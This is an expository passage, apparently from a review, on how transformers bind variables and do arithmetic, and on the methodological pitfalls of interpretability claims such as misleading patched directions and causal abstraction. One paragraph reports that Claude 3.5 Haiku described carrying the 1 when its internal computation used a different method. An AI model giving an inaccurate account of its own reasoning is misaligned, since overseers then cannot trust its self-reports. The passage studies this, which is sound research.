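Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols. One version had separate MLP weights for each position, another used the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and a third replaced the multiplication of queries and keys with a small learned network. The first two reached flip rates of 100% and the third about 90%. Finally, they trained a plain MLP without attention, which receives all the tokens at once as one long vector. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps instead of 20,000. It responded to fixed roles and to the reversed-role test much as the transformers did, and it also reached 100% on the binding task.

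This is surprising in view of Marcus's networks and of a more recent proof. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, considered tasks such as telling pairs like AA and BB from pairs like AB and BC. They prove that an MLP trained by the usual methods can't extend this to symbols that were absent from training, however much data it gets. Roughly, a classical MLP has separate inputs for C in first place and C in second place, and if training never used either, nothing tells the network that they are the same symbol. So it can't distinguish CC from CD. Transformers can learn the task if the data are varied enough, with an error of at most

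C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ)

with probability close to 1 − δ. Here n is the number of training examples, C is a constant, and ρ is large when no symbol is much more common than the others. Large transformers still fail if they have to output an unseen symbol instead of classifying it.

The two findings are compatible. Li and Webb tested new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary, so their MLP was never given an unseen symbol. Their MLP also starts by turning each token into the same vector at every position, apart from an added position vector. This gives it a way to recognise the same token in two places, which a classical MLP lacks, so the architecture still contributed something. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, provide independent support for taking MLPs seriously. Their MLPs did better than transformers, with less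 computing power, on several tasks that psychologists use to study relations, such as finding the odd one out. But when the task was to infer a numerical formula from examples, plain MLPs failed if the prompt contained many examples, while transformers mostly did not.

Li and Webb conclude that varied data, rather than architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. Their experiments support this for small networks and short, fixed prompts, but their signature of such mechanisms may be too easy to obtain. With two rules, the model only has to extract from the example whether the third token repeats the first or the second. Any network that gets this right for all tokens must represent that fact somehow. If it does so in roughly the same direction for all of them, exchanging the averages will switch the answer, so the flip rate can be 100% without any pointer or lookup. The MLP has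 no separate vectors for separate tokens, so the researchers had to change its entire hidden state. The MLP result therefore doesn't show that the network attaches a variable to a particular token.

The signature is informative because it separates models with equal accuracy and falls along with performance on reversed roles. It detects whether a model represents the rule independently of the tokens, which is only the first of the three stages in Llama. Even Li and Webb's transformers had only this first stage, with symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the last position held both tokens of the unfinished line in separate subspaces, and the middle layers appeared to rotate the right one into the subspace that determines the output. Probes trained on ABA prompts and tested on ABB prompts tracked a token's role in the first five layers and the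 right answer from the eighth layer on. Rotation works when there are always two candidates in the same two places. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, would produce the missing heads.

Changing the prompt layout could help decide between the two readings. In all these experiments, training and test prompts had the same length, so every item stayed in the same place. Moving the example a few tokens to the right would leave the rule unchanged. An attention head that compares tokens by content could still find the match, while a plain MLP would have to use weights not trained for those positions.

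## How models do arithmetic

To evaluate a line such as `z = q + 1`, a model has to look up the value of `q` and then add 1. Many language models can't add column by column, as people do on paper, because they don't process numbers as individual digits. In Llama 3, every number from 0 to 999 is a single token. Given `226 - 68 =`, the model receives four tokens and has to produce `158` in one step.

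Most findings about arithmetic inside transformers come from small networks and open models that answer without writing out their reasoning or running a program. Current models can do either, so these findings cover only part of how they do a long calculation.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, followed this subtraction through Llama 3 8B. They patched in activations from other calculations, such as `21 + 17 =`, to find the components that matter. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last token, and the MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. Multiplication had the lowest faithfulness, 0.90, and needed 20 attention heads instead of six. Faithfulness compares the logit of the right answer with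 the highest logit, so 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit solved 96% of the problems.

The researchers then examined single neurons. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector inside an MLP. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range, including 151 and 179 as well as 158. Other neurons respond to remainders or digit patterns. The first row of the table describes the real layer 24 neuron, and the other two rows are made-up examples of types that Nikankin and colleagues found.

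| What the neuron responds to | Answers it supports |
|---|---|
| answers from 150 to 180 | 150, 151, 152 and so on up to 180 |
| answers that end in 8 | 8, 18, 28 and so on |
| answers with remainder 2 after division by 3 | 2, 5, 8 and so on |

Only 158 gets support from all three, although none of them calculates 226 − 68. A neuron for a range of answers needs only a rough difference, and one for the last digit needs only the last digits of the two numbers. The model's first MLP supplies this kind of information. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8, and another to numbers over 100.

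About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 neurons for each operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic, requiring a 60% overlap between the problems on which a neuron is most active and the problems the heuristic covers. This threshold is strict for a narrow heuristic such as "the answer lies between 150 and 180" but lenient for a broad one such as "the first number is even". A neuron whose activity has nothing to do with evenness would still overlap with the second heuristic by about 50%, so some of the labels may mean little.

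The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems it covers, and by less on other problems. In a second test, Nikankin and colleagues used the numbers in each problem to work out which heuristics should apply. Removing neurons from those heuristics lowered accuracy much more than removing equally many from heuristics that shouldn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero.

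With numbers up to 300, Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions and 84% of multiplications. When the researchers compared 50 solved problems with 50 failed ones, the failed ones had more heuristic neurons associated with them, which is evidence against the idea that the model fails because too few heuristics apply. On the failed problems, those neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support. Stronger support for wrong answers might also play a part, but the comparison didn't measure it.

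Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They found no sign that these heuristics replaced an earlier method. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually over training and already accounted for most correct answers at the earliest stage the team examined.

### Addition as rotation

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can be much more orderly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers start again at 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In angles, nine o'clock is 270° and five hours are 150°, which add up to 420°, or a full turn plus the 60° of two o'clock.

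The network adds by rotation too. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The attention heads and the MLP combine two numbers according to

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and the matching formula for the sine. The last step then gives each possible answer c a score of

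cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is right. One circle isn't enough. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five values of k, and in the total of their scores the right answer stands out clearly.

Scores of this form explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed all the others. The network trained on only 30% of all pairs of numbers. It first memorised them, then suddenly got the other pairs right after about 10,000 passes through the data. The rotation mechanism had been growing gradually before this jump, which came as training removed the memorised answers. One formula covers every pair, including the 70% that the network never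 trained on, so this is a good example of an operation that works whatever the values.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks turn modular multiplication into addition. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 7. 3⁴ leaves 4, and 3⁵ leaves 5. To multiply 4 by 5, one can add the exponents to get 3⁹, which leaves the same remainder as 3³, namely 6. This is also the remainder of 20. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few frequencies were enough to describe the network, although modular multiplication had previously seemed to need a mixture of all of them.

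Even for modular addition, models do not all learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found qualitatively different mechanisms when they changed the training settings.

### Circles in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for rotation in three language models trained on ordinary text, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, the activations at a number fitted a combination of a straight line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix, because a circle stretched along a line makes a spiral.

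They tested the helix by patching. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, restoring the original activations at the first number raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. Replacing them with the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. Using only the nine directions along which the activations vary most, the same number of dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so a helix isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers.

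In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suppose that the MLPs use trigonometric formulas like those in the small network. The helix of the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama likely uses a modified method.

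GPT-J's representations of numbers lie almost on a line as well as on circles, but adding along the line is unreliable because small errors in position can change the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that closely matched these representations (R² = 0.997) and added positions along it. For answers below 100, this gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

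GPT-J's errors fit this picture. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. The last stage is a likelier cause than a failure to carry. The logits there rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers that are 10 apart get similar support. A failure to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and GPT-J's errors were no more common in such sums.

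In 2025, Anthropic reported a related split in one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is around 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, include exactly one that ends in 5, so the rough estimate and the last digit are enough to identify 95 without carrying. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught at school, including carrying the 1.

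If the estimate is too far off, this method gives an answer that is wrong by exactly 10, as most of GPT-J's wrong answers are. The two paths also correspond roughly to parts of the helix. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle with period 100 give the size. But the models are different, and the match doesn't prove that they use the same mechanism.

### Where the accounts meet

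Calendar questions provide the closest link between heuristics and circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle of their own and could rotate August by half a turn.

To show this, the researchers patched activations from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. Patching from the question about August made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such questions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never named a month. The model gives the wrong month for twenty months after October, but patching from that question often revealed the correct sum, 30. When the model got a month question wrong, patching revealed the correct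 sum 63% of the time, so the model often fails only when converting the sum to a month.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The model uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum modulo its period, on its own circle. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, illustrates this with 6 + 8. On the circle with period 5, the sum is 1 + 3 = 4. On the circle with period 10, it is 6 + 8 = 14, which is the same point as 4. The circles with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

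Individually, many of these neurons look like heuristics. One responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd one, and another when two even numbers add up to an even one. Ablating only these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. But the neurons in a group also combine their outputs. Each output is like an arrow on the group's circle, with its length set by the neuron's activity. The sum of these arrows points to the right answer, as Feucht and colleagues show for the problem of finding the time four hours after 18:00.

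The bag of heuristics and the rotation could therefore be one computation described at two levels. If a model represents numbers on a circle with period 10, we would expect to find neurons for answers that end in 8. Many of Nikankin and colleagues' neurons also sit in later layers than the 28, so they could be responding to a sum that has already been computed. A simple test would be to patch a different sum into layer 18 and check whether the later neurons for ranges and digit patterns switch to the new answer.

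The accounts do conflict about how the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent rules and see circles as only part of a more complex mechanism. Independent rules could leave gaps, such as a last digit that few neurons support, whereas a rotation requires neurons that cover the whole circle and balance each other. For addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence favours rotation, because the arrows add up as it requires. But Feucht and colleagues had to exaggerate the circles tenfold to steer the answers, which suggests that the model also relies on something else.

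The bag of heuristics still describes other operations better. Some of its neurons respond only when the two numbers are equal, others support a few unrelated results of a division, and neither kind has an obvious place on a circle. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests on GPT-J, the helix also did worse than the unrestricted directions at multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0.

The difference matters for symbol manipulation because a rotation applies the same step to all values and produces a result in the same format as its inputs, which another operation could use. Neurons that only raise the logits of likely answers don't produce a reusable number. Neither mechanism is the method people learn at school, and neither extends by itself to numbers longer than a token. GPT-J already represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones.

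Models that read digits one at a time need to combine them, so they may well work differently. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the inserted circuits for both addition and subtraction.

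### Symbols, word problems and code

A language model's answer to a calculation can change with how the calculation is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same 2,520 multiplications as plain symbols, as Python code and as word problems.

| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 73% | 48% |
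| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 97% | 65% |

The models might have a separate mechanism for each format, or one mechanism that some formats engage better than others. To find out, Naganna and colleagues identified the most important neurons for each format and kept those common to all three. For addition and subtraction, the models performed almost as well with only these shared neurons as with all the late MLP neurons, provided the shared set was large enough. Performance fell sharply as the shared neurons were removed, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

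The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one format but got wrong in another. During the failed attempt, they replaced the shared neurons' activations at the last token with those from the successful attempt. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% of the errors when the successful attempt was a word problem, but was less reliable when it was code. Replacing the activations of random neurons corrected almost no errors.

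Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The first part of the evidence supports a shared circuit, but the repairs are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The successful and failed attempts used the same two numbers, and the neurons are in the layers that write the answer, so the transfer may have delivered the finished answer. Transferring from a successful attempt with different numbers would be more informative, because if the neurons carry a result, the model should give the answer for those numbers. Naganna and colleagues describe such a control but discuss only the results for matching numbers and for random neurons.

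The repairs show that the last steps still work in the failed attempts, so the problem must lie in what reaches the shared neurons. Perhaps the model hasn't picked out the right numbers or operation from the text. The neurons also don't have exactly the same role in every format. In Llama 3 8B, only 31% of them, averaged over the four operations, had the same heuristic labels in all three formats. That is far more than the 5% or less that shuffled labels would give, and partial agreement was much higher.

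### Adding the values of variables

Word problems and programs often require a model to find a value before it can calculate. *Assign and Add* isolates this combination in a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. The model adds modulo 59, and either number may be a variable. A typical input, without its padding, is

```
c 1   f 17   a 42   + f 19 =
```

where f is 17, so the answer is 36. The plus sign comes first to tell the model that the sum is about to start.

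The model proceeds in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each number in the list copies the name in front of it, so the vector at 17 also contains f. The final `=` copies the f from the sum.
2. In the second layer, the `=` uses this f to find the 17. It copies the 17, along with the 19 that stands in the sum itself.
3. The MLP adds the two numbers by rotation, much as in Nanda and colleagues' network.

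The first two steps are the kind of dereferencing that Wu and colleagues found in their small transformer. The new finding is that the same MLP does the adding whether or not the model has to look anything up. Just before the MLP, the vector for a sum of two variables is almost identical to the vector for the same sum written with numbers. The researchers also removed attention to names and positions from the calculation and fed the MLP the two numbers directly, in the format the second head uses to copy them. The MLP got 99.94% of all pairs right.

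This separation lets the model handle combinations that were absent from its training data. The researchers left about 30% of all number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was left out, `c 1 + c 3` was too. The model got 99.4% of the sums with these pairs right. The researchers also kept some variables out of the first place in the sum and others out of the last. The model scored 99.6% on sums that put variables in those places. This is the same kind of test as the reversed roles in Li and Webb's experiments.

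To add unseen pairs correctly, the model had to see at least a quarter of all pairs in training. It also needed about one sum with two variables for every five without any. It learned addition first, within 5,000 training steps, and then learned to look up variables suddenly, between steps 5,300 and 5,400. For almost 10,000 steps after that, it still failed to connect the two abilities when the variable b stood in one of its forbidden places, because the heads attended too weakly to b there. In a second training run, the variable k caused the same kind of delay.

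The sums were easy to find because they always appeared in the same two positions near the end, and the first head relies partly on those positions. The padding changed only the positions of the assignments. The model had seen every variable and number before, and each variable was assigned a number directly, so the model never had to follow a chain such as `f = c` before adding. The results are strong evidence that a transformer can learn to look up a value and pass it to a separate operation, but they don't show how far this extends to longer programs or a different layout.

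### Written steps and tools

Current models can break a long calculation into steps by writing out their reasoning. For 226 − 68, they can work column by column: 16 − 8 = 8, then 11 − 6 = 5, then 1 for the hundreds. This is close to the school method. The written steps show the borrowing, which has no counterpart in a rotation, and the answer no longer has to fit in one token. The network still does each small subtraction internally, using whatever mixture of circles and heuristics it has learned, so it can still make mistakes.

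When a model uses a tool to subtract, it writes a line of code such as `print(226 - 68)`, and a Python interpreter does the calculation by an exact procedure. The model still has to choose the operation and put the right numbers in the right places. In a long word problem, it must keep track of which number belongs to which quantity, so a binding error can produce a wrong answer even when the arithmetic is correct.

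## Whether a circuit can prove symbol manipulation

Transformers contain circuits that look up variables, apply abstract rules and add numbers. It is tempting to conclude that these models manipulate symbols, but that follows only if four premises hold:

1. The parts that researchers found cause the behaviour.
2. These parts carry variables, not just positions or surface cues.
3. No rival description of them fits the evidence as well.
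4. What holds on the tested inputs holds on other inputs too.

A circuit can satisfy some of these premises but not others. For example, an attention head that copies the only number in a program causes the right answer to `b = 8, q = b`, but it doesn't use the fact that 8 was assigned to b.

### The parts cause the behaviour

Researchers often start looking for a circuit by picking out attention heads that attend to the right place. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how reliable this method is in three language models with about a billion active weights each. One task used prompts of the form "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. John lives in". In each model, Xu picked five heads based on how they attended to the right city.

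In Pythia 1B, removing these five heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%, while removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 percentage points. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and their output seems to have interfered with the real mechanism. When Xu excluded heads of this type and picked five others, removing those lowered accuracy to 32.8%. In OLMo 1B, however, the same filter excluded heads that the model needed. Attention patterns can therefore only suggest which heads matter, and Xu recommends ablating the heads one at a time to see which help.

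Interventions on whole heads deal with this objection, but a variable may occupy only a few directions within a vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. It adjusts a direction, or a set of them, until patching along it makes the model give the predicted answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test without being the one the model uses. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input:

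```
hidden units = (x, 0, x)
output       = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third
```

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Suppose we give the network the input 1 and patch in activations from a run with the input 5, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second. The patch splits this difference equally between the two units, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the predicted effect, but it works through a unit that was inactive in both runs.

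Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given text like "Mary and John were out shopping, and John handed the milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced how the model uses the order of the names and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the order. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire MLP increased that preference by 8%. Once they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

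Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same check to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output takes away 80% of the patch's effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore reject the correct answer. They also noted that the direction in GPT-2's MLP switched the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the switch rate is the wrong measure here, since three components that each shift the preference by half would together reverse it.

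Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to measure what the two sides disagree about. They prove that if a vector is split into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

effect of patching the whole = effect of patching one part + effect of patching the rest

A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. For GPT-2's MLP, the rest would have an effect of about −55%. Makelov and colleagues considered whether two parts of the MLP might cancel each other out, but thought it unlikely that so many layers would contain such pairs.

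Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that this happens because DAS training usually rewards larger effects, so it finds directions that have a large effect when patched without the rest of the vector, which would push the other way. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to maximise the new answer's probability. Researchers should therefore report the effect of patching the whole vector next to that of any learned direction. This comparison can't catch every misleading direction, because the one in the network with three hidden units has exactly the same effect as patching all three units.

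Much of the evidence on variable binding is less exposed to this problem, because researchers did not train their directions on the model's answers. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs by subtracting average activations, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched whole vectors. In the small transformer that follows variable assignments, researchers used classifiers to find the directions for names and numbers. Davies and colleagues, however, selected heads by their effect on the answer, so the comparison matters more for their circuit.

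### The parts carry variables

When a list has only two pairs, a successful patch usually switches the answer to the other candidate. A position signal ("the second pair"), a name signal ("Bob") and a direct pointer to the answer ("Thailand") can all cause that switch. To distinguish these three from each other and from no effect, a researcher needs four different answers, and therefore at least four groups in the list.

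Gur-Arieh and colleagues made this point about earlier work. Studies that favoured a purely positional account had tested lists of two or three groups and asked only about the last item in each group. Their results were correct for what they measured, but the tests could not have detected the other mechanisms. Other studies had used seven groups and found that position alone explained the answers poorly. With 20 groups, the mixture of mechanisms became clear.

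Ruling out surface cues requires a different control. Li and Webb patched between ABA and ABB examples that end in the same token, so that token can't explain the effect they found there. They also found an effect at the end of the prompt, but the tokens at that position differed too, so they didn't count it as clear evidence of the rule.

Even a perfect flip rate, like that of Li and Webb's network without attention, may show only that a network represents which rule applies. To show binding, an intervention has to change the value of one variable and leave the others unchanged.

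Defenders of symbolic accounts can fairly reply that a position can be more than a surface cue, since memory addresses are positions too. The test is whether the signal still leads to the right item after the layout changes. By that standard, Dai and colleagues' order tags are more like addresses than the small transformer's shortcut for line 1, because the tags barely moved when filler words came first, while the shortcut failed in shorter programs.

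### No rival description fits as well

Researchers usually define what it means for a network to run an algorithm using causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out in *Causal Abstraction*. The framework requires a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm describes the network if changing a variable and changing the corresponding activations always lead to matching results. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a network whose weights are set by hand to run a given algorithm. In a network trained on the same task, nothing in the weights indicates whether it runs that algorithm, so the translation has to be learned too.

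A learned translation can do too much of the work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if translations may be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm for its task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable
- in every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output
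- the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer still contains all the information in the input. A complex translation can therefore compute the algorithm's variable from the input and then choose activations that lead to the desired output, even if the network never computes that variable. The same long-standing worry about powerful probes thus applies to interventions too.

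The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues aligned untrained Pythia models, whose weights were random, with an algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John. When the translation was complex enough, the models' answers matched the algorithm's after every intervention. The same method aligned the algorithm with trained models that were too small to learn the task. With linear translations, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the success of the alignment tracked a model's actual ability much more closely during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but admit they can't formally justify preferring linear translations.

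*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations can fail to be unique in four ways. Several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, and one circuit can have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms can align perfectly with the same network, and one algorithm can align equally well with different parts of it. The network with three hidden units is a simple case of the last kind, because two directions both appear to carry x.

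The best reply is that a translation has to work on data it was not fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, their complex translation failed. It still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set is a weak safeguard. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, not that researchers could learn one from limited data and have it work on new names.

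Several descriptions of the same network can be true at once, so having more than one isn't always a problem. For example, a network can add numbers modulo 113 by rotating angles, and it is correct to describe it as doing either. The choice between descriptions matters when they predict different results. A network that follows a chain of variable assignments might copy a value along the chain or pass along a name, and these two descriptions can predict different outputs when a researcher replaces a name halfway through.

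### Four axioms and a logic puzzle

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which every step of a description, including the final answer, must match the network. One function translates activations into symbols, and another translates the symbols back. Four axioms limit how often the network and the description may disagree.

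| Axiom | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | runs the description from the input up to a given step, and compares its symbols with those read from the network |
| Component equivalence | runs one step of the description on symbols read from the network, and compares the result with the network's next state |
| Prefix replaceability | puts the description's result up to a given step into the network, and checks the final answer |
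| Component replaceability | replaces one step of the network with the description's version, and checks the final answer |

Testing single steps is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain may be wrong on half of them.

The researchers applied the axioms to a small transformer that solves 2-SAT, a logic puzzle. A formula such as

(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)

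is satisfiable if some choice of true and false makes every bracket true. Here x0 = true, x1 = false and x2 = false will do. The formulas had ten brackets and up to five variables, and the transformer classified 99.76% of them correctly.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the model's first layer collects the two parts of each bracket at a single token. In the second layer, 34 MLP neurons respond to formulas that are satisfied by particular assignments of true and false to the variables. Any one of these neurons makes the model answer "satisfiable" if it is active enough. Five variables have only 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, so the model can in effect try them all.

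The account of the first layer did well in testing. Ignoring order within a bracket, the brackets read from the activations matched the real ones throughout the test set. Replacing the layer's output with standard vectors for the brackets changed the model's answer on about 4% of formulas.

The researchers compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple one gives each neuron a list of choices, any of which activates it. The other uses decision trees, so a choice can also make a neuron less active.

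| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| formulas on which the description gets at least one neuron wrong | 31% | 18% |
| formulas on which the replacement changes the answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description preserves the answers better, although it predicts the neurons less accurately. A researcher who checked only the answers would choose it and be wrong more often about what happens inside the network. With both replacements, the researchers also had to set active neurons well above the threshold at which they counted as active. When they didn't, the answer changed on about 13% of formulas with the simple lists and 25% with the trees, so treating each neuron as just on or off leaves out something the network uses.

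The axioms still leave researchers to decide which differences between internal states matter. Palumbo and colleagues also tested the rotation account of addition modulo 113. It passed almost perfectly when they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal, but it failed on every input when they instead compared the middle step's numbers rounded to one decimal place. The researchers caution that their axioms may not be sufficient in every case.

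### What holds on the tested inputs holds beyond them

The axioms measure errors on a chosen set of inputs, and researchers often choose inputs that the model answers correctly. In the tests of factual recall that Wu and colleagues discuss in their reply, the model must be able to recall both facts in a pair. Tang and colleagues likewise restricted many of their experiments with boxes to cases the model got right, although it made many mistakes on the full task.

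There is a good reason for this. If a model answers "banana" when asked for the value of b, there is no right answer for a patch to switch. But the selection favours whichever mechanism is more accurate. Suppose a model uses a general mechanism on a share *g* of prompts and a heuristic on the rest, and that they are right with probabilities *a* and *h*. Among the correct answers, the general mechanism's share is

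g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·h)

Suppose the general mechanism handles 40% of prompts and is always right, while the heuristic handles the other 60% and is right half the time. The general mechanism then produces 0.4/0.7, or 57%, of the correct answers. A researcher who studied only those answers would conclude that the model mostly uses the general mechanism, although it uses the heuristic on most prompts. The distortion is small for a model that is right 98% of the time but can be large for one that is right 30%.

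Prompts that a model answers incorrectly can be informative. When Feucht and colleagues asked a model about months, it often did the addition correctly even when it named the wrong month. A study of only correct answers would have missed this.

Researchers can also select inputs by format without noticing. If the study of the small transformer had included only programs whose answer was on line 2 or later, it would have found the general mechanism and missed the shortcut.

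Generalising from one model to others is even riskier. Xu ran four tasks on three models and looked for the type of attention head whose removal did the most damage. No two of the twelve pairings of task and model had both the same type of head and a similar effect size. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered Pythia 1B's performance by 82 percentage points but slightly improved OLMo 1B's. A circuit found in one model is therefore only a hypothesis about the next. The models may still run the same algorithm, since different heads could carry out the same steps.

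### From heuristic neurons to "no algorithm"

Finding that individual neurons follow narrow rules also doesn't show that a model lacks a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons involved in arithmetic each follow such a rule, and concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics instead of a robust algorithm. But a calculator follows a general procedure for addition even though no single logic gate in it adds numbers, and a list of what each gate responds to would look like a collection of small rules.

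The 2-SAT transformer is a trained network in which this happens. Its 34 neurons individually look like heuristics, because each covers only some of the ways to satisfy a formula, and the pattern is irregular. Together they carry out exhaustive search, which is a complete algorithm for five variables. Similarly, when Llama 3.1 8B does addition, neurons that look like separate rules combine to perform a rotation.

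This is a difference between levels of description. In David Marr's terms, a list of neurons belongs to the implementation level and an algorithm to the level above it, so evidence about one doesn't refute a claim about the other. But a set of heuristics counts as an algorithm only if the higher-level description predicts something that the list of neurons does not. If the transformer searches exhaustively, every possible assignment of true or false to the variables needs at least one neuron that responds to it. Disabling all the neurons for one assignment should then make the model wrongly reject exactly those formulas that only this assignment satisfies. A loose collection of heuristics could have gaps anywhere, so its errors would not follow this pattern.

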